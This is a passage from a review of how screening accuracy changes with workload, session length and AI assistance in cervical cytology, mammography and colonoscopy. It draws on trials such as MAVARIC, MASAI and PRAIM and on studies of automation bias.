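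### Reading a slide by hand

A cytotechnologist (in England, a cytoscreener) moves the slide under a microscope in overlapping steps until they have seen all of it. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports that in the English programme at the time, a second person then gave every apparently normal slide a 90-second rapid review, and senior staff checked the suspicious ones.

Abnormal cells are easy to miss because they may be few, small, pale or hidden among blood and inflammatory cells. Only about 6.7% of women screened in England in 2008–9 had an abnormal result, and serious abnormalities were much rarer. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020) links misses in manual reading to low prevalence.

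In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on women harmed when laboratories missed abnormalities. Some of these laboratories had workloads of 200 or more slides a day, according to a presentation by Birdsong (2012). Congress passed a law the following year, and regulations in 1993 set a limit of 100 slides a day, although Birdsong notes that there were no robust data to support it. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) gives the rule as 100 slides in no less than eight hours, or 4.8 minutes per slide. Supervisors must also set a limit for each person based on that person's performance.

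The English guidance that Kitchener and colleagues cite limited time on task, rather than task load as the American ceiling does. The guidance recommended at most five hours of microscope work a day, with a complete break at least every two hours.

### Twenty-two fields instead of a whole slide

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in June 2003 (FDA, *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System*, 2003). The system scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, where the cells have large or dark nuclei. A motorised microscope then takes the cytotechnologist to each field in turn. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest of the slide. If anything looks abnormal, or if the system fails to select any fields, they examine the whole slide by hand, which is called a full manual review.

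A competing system, FocalPoint, selects ten fields. It also ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells and labels up to a quarter of them "no further review", so a laboratory can file them unread.

Selecting fields is closer to pre-screening than to marking, because the cytotechnologist may never see the rest of the slide. A selected field is also only a weak sign of abnormality. The ThinPrep system presents 22 fields even on a healthy slide, so nearly all the fields a cytotechnologist sees are harmless.

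### The MAVARIC trial

The MAVARIC trial tested both systems in one large Manchester laboratory between 2006 and 2009, using slides from 72,837 women. A random third (24,566) had only a manual reading, while the other 48,271 had both a manual and a guided reading. The manual readers did not know which slides would also have a guided reading. When the two readings disagreed, the woman's care was based on the worse result, so doctors could follow up abnormalities that only one method had found.

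The main outcome was the detection of high-grade disease, meaning cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat. Guided reading found 92 cases for every 100 that manual reading found. If manual reading finds 79% of all cases, as an earlier estimate suggests, the difference is 6.3 percentage points. The researchers had decided in advance that they would accept a loss of less than five. (The report prints the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.92 as 0.85 to 0.95. But 83 cases turned up only in manual reading and 31 only in guided reading, which implies an interval of about 0.89 to 0.95.)

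Part of the difference may come from a stricter criterion. Guided reading classed 4.2% of slides as mildly abnormal or borderline, compared with 5.5% for manual reading. It also led to fewer unnecessary referrals. Manual reading would have sent 250 more women for a closer examination of the cervix, 47 of whom had high-grade disease.

The researchers re-examined 61 cases of high-grade disease that guided reading had missed and manual reading had caught. In 15 of them, reviewers saw no abnormal cells in any selected field. In the other 46, the machine had selected the right place, but the person had overlooked the abnormality or judged it too mild. The previous section's calculation of when an aid helps assumed that people accept every correct mark, but here they often did not.

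Reviewers then tried to explain 39 of these human errors. Nine slides had very few cells, and on seven the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field, where a person reading by hand would have seen them again in the next overlapping view. The reviewers found no reason for another nine errors, which either lapses or a stricter criterion could explain.

Guided reading may also have made lapses more likely. All five cytoscreeners who used the systems strongly agreed that it was more monotonous, and four found it easier to concentrate when reading by hand. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, a 2011 review, however, lists less fatigue and greater job satisfaction among the benefits of such systems. Kitchener and colleagues suggest that monotony could reduce vigilance, but the survey of cytoscreeners recorded opinions and did not measure detection over time. Inexperience is a less likely explanation,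 because disagreements between the two methods were equally common throughout the three years.

The "no further review" label did better. FocalPoint gave it to 22% of slides, which contained 10 of the 321 cases of high-grade disease (3.1%). Among routine screening samples, the labelled slides contained 2 of 222 cases. Removing these slides would have raised the prevalence of high-grade disease in the rest only from about 1.5% to 1.9%. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing guided reading but thought that using automation to remove such slides deserved further consideration.

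One comparison was more favorable to guided reading. Kitchener and colleagues describe a Scottish evaluation that randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to guided or manual reading. High-grade abnormalities appeared in 1.45% of samples with guided reading and 1.38% with manual reading, but the difference was not statistically significant. MAVARIC is the better test of what people miss, because the Scottish researchers counted abnormal slides rather than confirmed disease, and nobody read the same slide both ways.

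### How the saved time was used

Near the end of the trial, cytoscreeners spent several weeks using only one method at a time and recorded their work.

| | Manual reading | Guided, ThinPrep | Guided, FocalPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per hour of first reading | 9 | 19 | 20 |
| Slides per day | 40–42 | 66 | 75 |
| Hours of first reading per day | 4.5–4.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Hours of rapid review per day | 1.3–1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

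Reading speed doubled, but the number of slides per day rose by only 60–80% because more first readings created more slides for rapid review, which took up much of the time saved. Even so, a laboratory with 80,000 slides a year would need six full-time cytoscreeners instead of eight or nine.

In the United States, the daily limit on slides rose along with reading speed. The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with the ThinPrep imager, twice the limit for manual reading. The limit for FocalPoint was 170, according to a presentation by Faison (2012).

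These figures came from small trials with unusually short reading days. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, reports that the fastest reader in the ThinPrep trial averaged 4.2 hours a day. The manufacturer scaled this reader's output up to eight hours, which gave 230 slides. That assumes people can keep the same pace and accuracy for the second four hours, which nobody had tested.

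Elsheikh also calculated that a workload of 200 slides a day allows 144 seconds per slide, of which handling and computer work take about 91. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

Few laboratories worked that fast. In a survey of 31 American laboratories described by Elsheikh, 42% of those outside hospitals averaged more than 100 slides per person per day, but none averaged more than 140. The large commercial laboratories barely took part. Elsheikh says some laboratories encouraged staff to meet individual "productivity expectations", which they distinguished from quotas.

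### What happened when readers sped up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, tested the effect of such expectations on three cytotechnologists at a laboratory in Indianapolis. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more, and for the last two weeks they tried to go about 15% faster still. The researchers told them this was not a quota. Other staff re-read all 9,667 slides.

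| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Hours of reading per day | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Slides with a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in misses was not statistically significant, and neither was a fall in high-grade findings from 0.9% to 0.7%. The paper reports a clearly significant fall in abnormal findings, but its figures for the fastest phase are inconsistent. The three readers' separate counts give 8.6% abnormal, which is still a significant fall, but the combined total of 300 abnormal slides among 3,107 gives 9.7%, which would not be significant.

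Other evidence suggests that the readers' criterion rose. Among slides reported as borderline, the share from women who tested positive for human papillomavirus, the cause of nearly all cervical cancer, increased from 48% to 59%, as would happen if readers had stopped reporting the least convincing cases. In interviews afterwards, they said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to review the whole slide. Two had used timers to keep up their pace. They had sometimes been unsure whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

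A study of three other cytotechnologists using FocalPoint found a similar pattern (Elsheikh, 2012). Their workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, and the share of slides they called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. In both studies, everyone went through the phases in the same order, so several weeks of hard work may have contributed to the decline.

The number of slides read per day does not fully explain how well guided reading detects disease. A review cited in Elsheikh (2015) found that the ThinPrep imager consistently improved high-grade detection at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above that. MAVARIC readers were within this range, at 66 to 75 slides a day with guidance, yet guided reading still found less disease than manual reading.

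### Counting half-slides

Laboratories counted guided slides in different ways, so in July 2010 the FDA issued a notice on how to do it. A slide counts as half if the person looks only at the selected fields, as one if they read it entirely by hand, and as one and a half if they do both. The total must not exceed 100. If a person looks at the selected fields on N slides and goes on to a full manual review of a share f of them, the count is:

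N × (0.5 + f)

The daily limit rises as readers fully review a smaller share of their slides. It is about 143 slides when they fully review 20%, and about 189 when they fully review 3%, the lowest rate Elsheikh found in published studies.

By this count, the Indianapolis readers' workload rose from about 66 to 83, so even their fastest pace was well within the limit. The FDA warned in its notice that the maximum "should never be used as an expectation for daily productivity". Hologic (2021), which makes the ThinPrep system, gives a similar warning in its manual.

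In 2011, an American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended a workload limit below the FDA's. A laboratory's average should not exceed 70 counted slides per person per day, which is equivalent to 100 actual slides if 20% get a full review. At least 15% of slides should get a full review, or twice the share with abnormal cells if that is higher. The task force also recommended no more than seven hours of reading in an eight-hour shift, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. The published version, *American society of cytopathology workload recommendations for automated pap test screening* (Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues, 2013), calls the FDA's limits "extremely high".

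Rules for individual limits still matter. A 2026 document on proposed revisions to the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* includes a requirement to reassess screeners at least every six months, and every three months during their first year with a semi-automated device.

### Workload or time on task?

The Indianapolis study measured the effect of a faster pace, not of longer hours. The readers spent less time reading each day in the fastest phase because they ran out of slides, so longer hours cannot explain why they found fewer abnormalities.

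Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Does the time of day or weekday affect screening accuracy?*, came closer to measuring time on task by comparing the morning and afternoon results of four cytotechnologists who used the ThinPrep imager. The study lasted eight months, according to Lane (2011), in *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*. There was no overall pattern. Two of the four found significantly fewer abnormal slides in the afternoon, when they also read faster. Another found fewer borderline slides in the morning but more slides with low-grade changes.

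The afternoon decline in two readers resembles the faster, more cautious reading that develops over a long mammography session. But the afternoon also follows a lunch break, and the comparison does not separate hours worked from time of day. Elsheikh (2012) says that most cytotechnologists' performance declines after four hours, a stronger claim than these results support. All four readers used the imager, so the study cannot show whether guided reading made any decline steeper.

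### AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems replace the microscope with a screen. Hologic's Genius system photographs the whole slide, and a neural network selects suspicious objects and displays them in a gallery, according to Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm*. A cytologist judges the images and returns to the glass slide if the diagnosis is uncertain.

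Reading has become faster again. Kathleen Murphy and co-authors found that a review took 70.1 seconds with Genius and 138.0 seconds with the older ThinPrep imager, and that agreement with the final diagnosis was similar. At the new speed, a person could review about 410 slides in eight uninterrupted hours, but a regulator who based a limit on that calculation would repeat the mistake of 2003.

Studies of other AI systems have reported good average accuracy. In the 2020 study of 700,000 women in China, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results AI had classed as normal. *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* (2024) describes a randomized comparison of how well each method separated abnormal slides from normal ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. AI alone scored 0.944, cytopathologists alone 0.959, and cytopathologists with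 AI 0.995.

These results average accuracy and reading time over many slides, so they do not show how a reader's detection changes between the first and last hours of a shift. Digital systems could make that easier to study if they recorded the time of every decision, as the English breast screening software did. Researchers could then compare early and late slides, with and without AI, at the same daily workload.

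## AI triage and second alerts in breast screening

Cervical laboratories used automation mainly to reduce the time spent reading each slide. Breast screening programmes are testing AI to set how many people read each mammogram, label normal-looking cases before they are read, or alert readers who dismiss a suspicious case. The two main studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, together followed more than half a million women and counted cancers found in actual screening. Neither study lists time on task as an outcome, so they don't show whether AI changed any decline in readers' vigilance over a session.

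### How AI fits into double reading

In the MASAI trial, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the cases scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas to help radiologists find them, so the trial cannot separate the effects of triage and marking.

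PRAIM tested software from the German company Vara. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the software's two signals in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. One is a "normal" tag in the list of waiting cases, which marked those the AI classified as highly unsuspicious. Radiologists still had to read these cases.

The "safety net" operated after the radiologist had read a case without help. If the radiologist judged the case unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider and marked where the problem might be. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion.

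AI can also replace one of the two readers or act as a third. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist and AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement in the same study. Two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and AI could send further cases to the group discussion.

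### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The figures for cancers found at screening come from a 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. d′ is calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

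| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| d′ of the whole process | 3.03 | 2.81 |

AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%. False alarms did not increase, so the gain in hits did not come simply from a lower criterion.

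The result for interval cancers is less clear. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial only just met its standard. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a summary by the news site ecancer, overstates the result by presenting the 12% as an established reduction. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but the researchers reported this difference only descriptively.

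Adding the two kinds of cancer gives about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without, although random assignment should have made the groups almost equally likely to have cancer. Some of the difference probably comes from cancers that standard reading missed and that had not yet caused symptoms. If so, the true hit rate of standard reading is below 73.8%, and AI helped more than the table suggests. But some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm. If none of them would have, the hit rate for cancers that matter would be about 77% with AI, only three points higher than without it. The next screening round should help distinguish these explanations.

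In early 2026, MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Gommers and her colleagues think programmes may now consider adopting AI-supported screening. The European position paper goes further and says the results confirm a future role for AI-supported reading in screening.

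### The German study

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, of whom 260,739 had at least one reader who used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The adjustment was essential because radiologists chose for each case whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the cases tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because that viewer had better tools for examining suspicious images. The harder cases therefore tended to end up in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues tested their correction in simulations and several alternative analyses, but the correction cannot give the same assurance as random assignment. Some of the researchers worked for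 Vara.

The safety net and the normal tag had very different effects.

| AI group (260,739 women) | Cases tagged "normal" | Safety net |
|---|---|---|
| Cases selected by AI | 154,891 | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown | – | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | – | 1,077 |
| Cases sent to group discussion | 8,032 | not reported |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |

The 204 cancers found after an accepted alert made up 12% of all cancers in the AI group, or 0.8 per 1,000 women. The adjusted gain was 1.0 per 1,000, so the safety net may explain most of it. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with a few cancers per thousand in ordinary screening.

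Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That is probably too strong, because the second reader might have flagged some of them anyway. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancer still confined to the milk ducts, made up 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and some DCIS would never become dangerous. The PRAIM results were published without data on interval cancers, so nobody could yet tell how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

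The normal tag may have made radiologists read less carefully. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged cases in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group. This difference is consistent with automation complacency, but it rests on only 45 cancers and is on the edge of statistical significance. Complacent readers should also have sent fewer tagged cases to discussion, but the rates were almost the same, at 5.2% with AI and 5.1% without.

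Selection is a plausible alternative explanation. A radiologist who saw something worrying in a tagged case might have switched viewers to mark it for colleagues. If the other reader had not used the AI software either, that switch would have moved the case out of the AI group.

### How triage changes prevalence

Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and AI removes 5,900 cases, 2 of them with cancer. The remaining 4,100 cases contain 58 cancers, so prevalence rises from 0.6% to about 1.4%. In PRAIM, the prevalence of detected cancers would similarly have risen from 0.62% to 1.42% if radiologists had read only the untagged cases.

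Higher prevalence should reduce misses, but probably not by much. Kunar (2022) recounts in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that in the original laboratory study of rare targets, misses fell from 30% to 16% when prevalence rose from 1% to 10%. If each tenfold rise in prevalence reduces misses by the same amount, a rise from 0.6% to 1.4% should reduce them by about five percentage points.

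The improvement in hit rate has to make up for the two cancers that nobody sees. A radiologist who finds 70% of the original 60 cancers finds 42, and would need a hit rate of 72.4% to find 42 of the remaining 58. With the full five-point improvement, the radiologist would find about 43 or 44, a gain of one or two. If prevalence affects experienced radiologists less than volunteers, triage might only match the original number of cancers found, while still saving a lot of work.

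The criterion should also fall, bringing more false alarms among the remaining cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) gives an extreme example. Three radiologists shared the reading of 758 old screening mammograms. Half were from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, a proportion the radiologists did not know. They read the cases without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The table compares their post-discussion decisions with those of the original screening radiologists.

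| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Half the cases with cancer, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Half the cases with cancer, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | 0.20 |

The criterion was far lower than in ordinary screening. The fall in d′ is harder to attribute to prevalence, because the study radiologists had no earlier mammograms or medical histories to consult, and different people had read the cases originally. AI then partly reversed the change in criterion. Its makers had not designed it for a list where half the women had cancer, and the researchers had set its threshold to match radiologists in normal screening. Radiologists who changed their minds mostly went from suspicious to normal. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed.

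A rise to 1.4% would have a much smaller effect. Total false alarms would probably still fall because radiologists would no longer read the removed cases, although they rarely recall women with such cases. In PRAIM's comparison group, cases tagged "normal" made up 53% of all cases but only 15% of recalls.

MASAI's form of triage changes prevalence differently, because radiologists still read every case, the top-scoring ones twice and the rest once. Suppose that a tenth of the 10,000 cases get the top score and that these contain 52 of the 60 cancers (87%). The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to that share of screen-detected cancers in the Norwegian data. In this example, radiologists would do 11,000 readings instead of 20,000, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the trial's 44%. If a programme kept the two groups on separate lists, prevalence would be 5.2% on the top-scoring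 list and 0.09% on the other.

The second list would severely test vigilance, and PRAIM's readers could face an even longer search if they used a tab in Vara's software that showed only cases tagged "normal", one after another, for fast reading. Radiologists found a cancer in about one in 5,800 tagged cases. At the average of 39 seconds per case, that is one cancer in 63 hours of reading. If rare targets raise the criterion and shorten searches, these effects should be strongest here. Mixing tagged and untagged cases would avoid such long runs, though readers would still expect a tagged case to be normal.

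### A day of harder cases

Removing the easy cases also reduces reading time by less than it reduces the number of cases. PRAIM's radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged case and 67 seconds on an untagged one. If AI removed 5,900 of 10,000 cases, the number of cases would fall by 59%, but reading time would fall by 46%, from about 140 hours to 76.

In a two-hour session, a radiologist would read about 107 cases instead of 143, but those cases would contain an average of 1.5 cancers instead of 0.9. A larger share of the cases would also need a difficult decision. In PRAIM's comparison group, at least one reader flagged 18% of the untagged cases for discussion, compared with 11% of all cases.

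It is unclear whether using AI triage to remove clearly normal cases would lessen or worsen a decline over the session. If the decline comes from learning that cancer is rare, more frequent cancers should help. If it comes from depleted mental resources, removing easy cases could make it worse, since they may serve as short rests. In England, radiologists reading without AI sped up over a long session with little measurable drop in cancer detection, but speeding up may be less safe when fewer cases are clearly normal. However, radiologists would also read fewer cases per hour, which may help, since baggage screeners' hit rates declined less when they viewed fewer images per minute.

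*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* considers replacing one of the two readers at Norwegian breast centres with AI. This would halve the number of screening readings but have only a low to moderate effect on the radiologists' total workload, because they also examine women with symptoms. A programme could use the time saved to shorten reading sessions, or it could give each person more cases, as some cervical laboratories did.

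### When the AI is wrong

Programme averages can hide cases in which AI leads a radiologist to the wrong answer. To study these cases, researchers deliberately show people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

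| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a case look more suspicious than it was. But these figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the difficult cases without a suggestion. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a wrong recall decision.

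Experience protected readers more fully in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Nine readers and 20 cases are too few to show that experts are immune.

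*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the English programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

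False marks did not mislead readers in the same way. Of the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. Perhaps they found these marks easy to dismiss, but had no mark to assess when the AI missed a cancer.

The eye movements changed much less than the hit rate. In the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without. The average fixation was also 0.02 seconds shorter with AI, in the healthy cases with false marks according to Taib and colleagues' conference abstract, but in the cancers that the AI missed according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Either way, such small changes can hardly explain the loss of nearly half the hits. Readers may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked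 them.

A 2025 eye-tracking study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had more favourable results. Twelve radiologists read 150 cases, half of them with cancer. With AI, their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They looked at the cancers for about a second longer, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast's area instead of 11.1%.

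Concentrating on marked areas could produce both results, since it is efficient when the marks are right but risky when they are wrong. It did not save time. Readings took about 30 seconds with or without AI in the 2025 study, and in Taib's study the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Neither study reports whether readers relied more on the marks late in a session.

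### Computer marks and rare cancers

Most of these experiments used sets in which at least half the cases showed cancer. Kunar and colleagues tested computer marks when cancers were rare, using volunteers without medical training. In one experiment, 24 volunteers looked for one type of cancer inserted into real mammograms. A red box surrounded 60% of the cancers, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box.

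| Share of cancers missed | Cancer in half the images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

The volunteers coped well with missing marks when cancers were common, but when cancers were rare, they missed a quarter of the unmarked ones. A separate group without computer help missed 10.2% of cancers when cancers were rare. Weighting the three results by how often each occurred gives an overall miss rate of 11.5% with marks, so the benefit of correct marks and the harm from the other two roughly cancelled out.

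The pattern was different when volunteers looked for a range of masses, which is closer to a radiologist's task. They missed 20.0% of rare cancers without computer help, and 16.3% of the cancers left unmarked in an experiment with computer marks. The false alarm rate was 13.1% without computer help and 32.2% on unmarked images in the experiment with marks. These averages imply a d′ of about 1.96 without help and 1.44 with marks. The volunteers in the experiment with marks were more willing to report a cancer and worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The comparison is again between separate groups, so differences between the people may explain part of the result.

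Showing the marks later may reduce the harm. In an experiment by Kunar, volunteers missed 29% of cancers when the marks appeared with the image, and 21% when they first answered without help and then saw the marks. False alarms did not increase. However, with the delay, volunteers missed 11% of correctly marked cancers instead of 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. PRAIM's radiologists likewise rejected just over half the alerts they saw, though many of those rejections may have been right.

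When volunteers could choose whether to see the marks after answering, they asked for them on only 34% of images and missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically. PRAIM's safety net avoids this problem by interrupting the reader, but only when the AI's assessment differs strongly from the reader's.

Knowing that a second check will follow might still make the first search less careful. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) raised this concern in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, an experiment with non-expert observers. According to Kunar, the observers searched less of the image at first when they expected computer marks afterwards. Kunar's volunteers nevertheless found more cancers overall when the marks came after their first search, so a less thorough first search need not outweigh the benefit of the second look.

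Warnings can also help if they are strong enough. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling volunteers about the drawbacks of computer marks made no difference, but a stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced over-reliance. Nobody has shown how long the effect of such a warning would last in a reader who notices no AI mistakes for weeks.

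### From reader studies to screening programmes

Reader studies are better at showing how AI can cause harm than at predicting how much it will cause. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes in their test, in which it missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If an AI missed only one cancer in ten, the same fall in readers' hit rate on the missed cancers, from 71% to 39%, would lower their overall hit rate by 3.2 points. By the break-even reasoning for automated aids, a reader with AI would still find more cancers than a reader alone if the AI raised the hit rate on the other cancers by more than about 3.6 points.

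The risk of harm would be greater if the AI missed many of the hardest cancers. In the Norwegian data, the newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. The older version did just as well on interval cancers, so the update mainly improved the ranking of cancers that radiologists were already finding.

High cancer prevalence in a test can make AI look better or worse than it would in screening. In Kunar and colleagues' experiment, it made leaving cancers unmarked seem almost harmless. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, it made radiologists so ready to report cancer that AI lowered their hit rate, whereas hits rose with AI in MASAI. Reader studies also often test one person alone, while screening programmes may have a second reader and a group discussion to catch mistakes.

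Older computer aids showed that promising test results may not carry over to practice. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. MASAI is stronger evidence for modern AI because it counted cancers in a working screening programme. Given the average gain in MASAI, automation bias probably doesn't cancel out the benefit of AI in that setting, but it could still cause radiologists to miss particular cancers.

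Pesapane advises radiologists to notice when they are reading faster, because they can feel fatigue but not automation bias. But readers also speed up over long sessions without AI, so faster reading alone would not show automation bias. If MASAI's records include the time of each decision, researchers could check whether the detection rate for cancers with low AI scores fell more steeply over a session with AI than without it. A steeper fall would suggest that readers were relying more on the AI as the session went on.

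## Colonoscopy late in a session, with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor or specially trained nurse passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and then slowly pulls it back. They search for polyps mostly during this withdrawal, which usually lasts seven to ten minutes. Folds in the bowel's lining can hide a polyp from the camera, and a visible polyp may appear only briefly at the edge of the screen.

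Many doctors do one colonoscopy after another for half a day or longer. Several research teams have compared procedures done early and late in these sessions, both with and without AI, so colonoscopy comes closest to a direct test of whether AI changes any decline in detection.

### The adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, doctors look mainly for adenomas, polyps that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer before their next examination. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that each extra percentage point of ADR goes with a 3% lower risk. By that estimate, patients of a doctor with an ADR of 25% have about a 16% higher risk than patients of a doctor with an ADR of 30%.

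ADR is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. If P is the share of patients who have an adenoma, and h is the chance that the doctor finds at least one in such a patient, then:

ADR = P × h

An ADR of 30% could mean that 40% of patients have adenomas and that doctors find at least one in 75% of those patients. If ADR drops to 25% late in the day, doctors may be finding adenomas in only 62.5% of the patients who have them, or they may still be finding them in 75% but only a third of the late patients have any. ADR also ignores false alarms, so a drop could reflect either a stricter criterion or poorer discriminability. And because it counts each patient only once, it doesn't fall when a doctor searches less carefully after finding the first adenoma.

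Researchers can count misses directly by examining the same patient twice in succession. Such studies suggest that doctors miss about one adenoma in five, according to *Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

A higher ADR with AI may prevent less cancer than the 3% estimate implies. In the Danish trial reported in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025), nearly all the extra adenomas found with AI were 5 millimetres across or smaller. The researchers cite a calculation that doctors must remove 2,352 polyps of that size to prevent one cancer over ten years. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lopez Dominici and Wallace, 2026) describes the benefit as most consistent for tiny polyps and less consistent for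 advanced ones.

### Does detection fall during the day?

Several studies have found that doctors working without AI detect less later in the day or when tired. Lu and colleagues cite one in which doctors who worked all day had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 26.1% in the morning and 21.0% in the afternoon. In another, polyp detection fell by 4.6% with each hour of the day. *Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by the time of day* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a Korean study that reported an ADR of 42.6% for rested doctors and 25.0% for tired ones.

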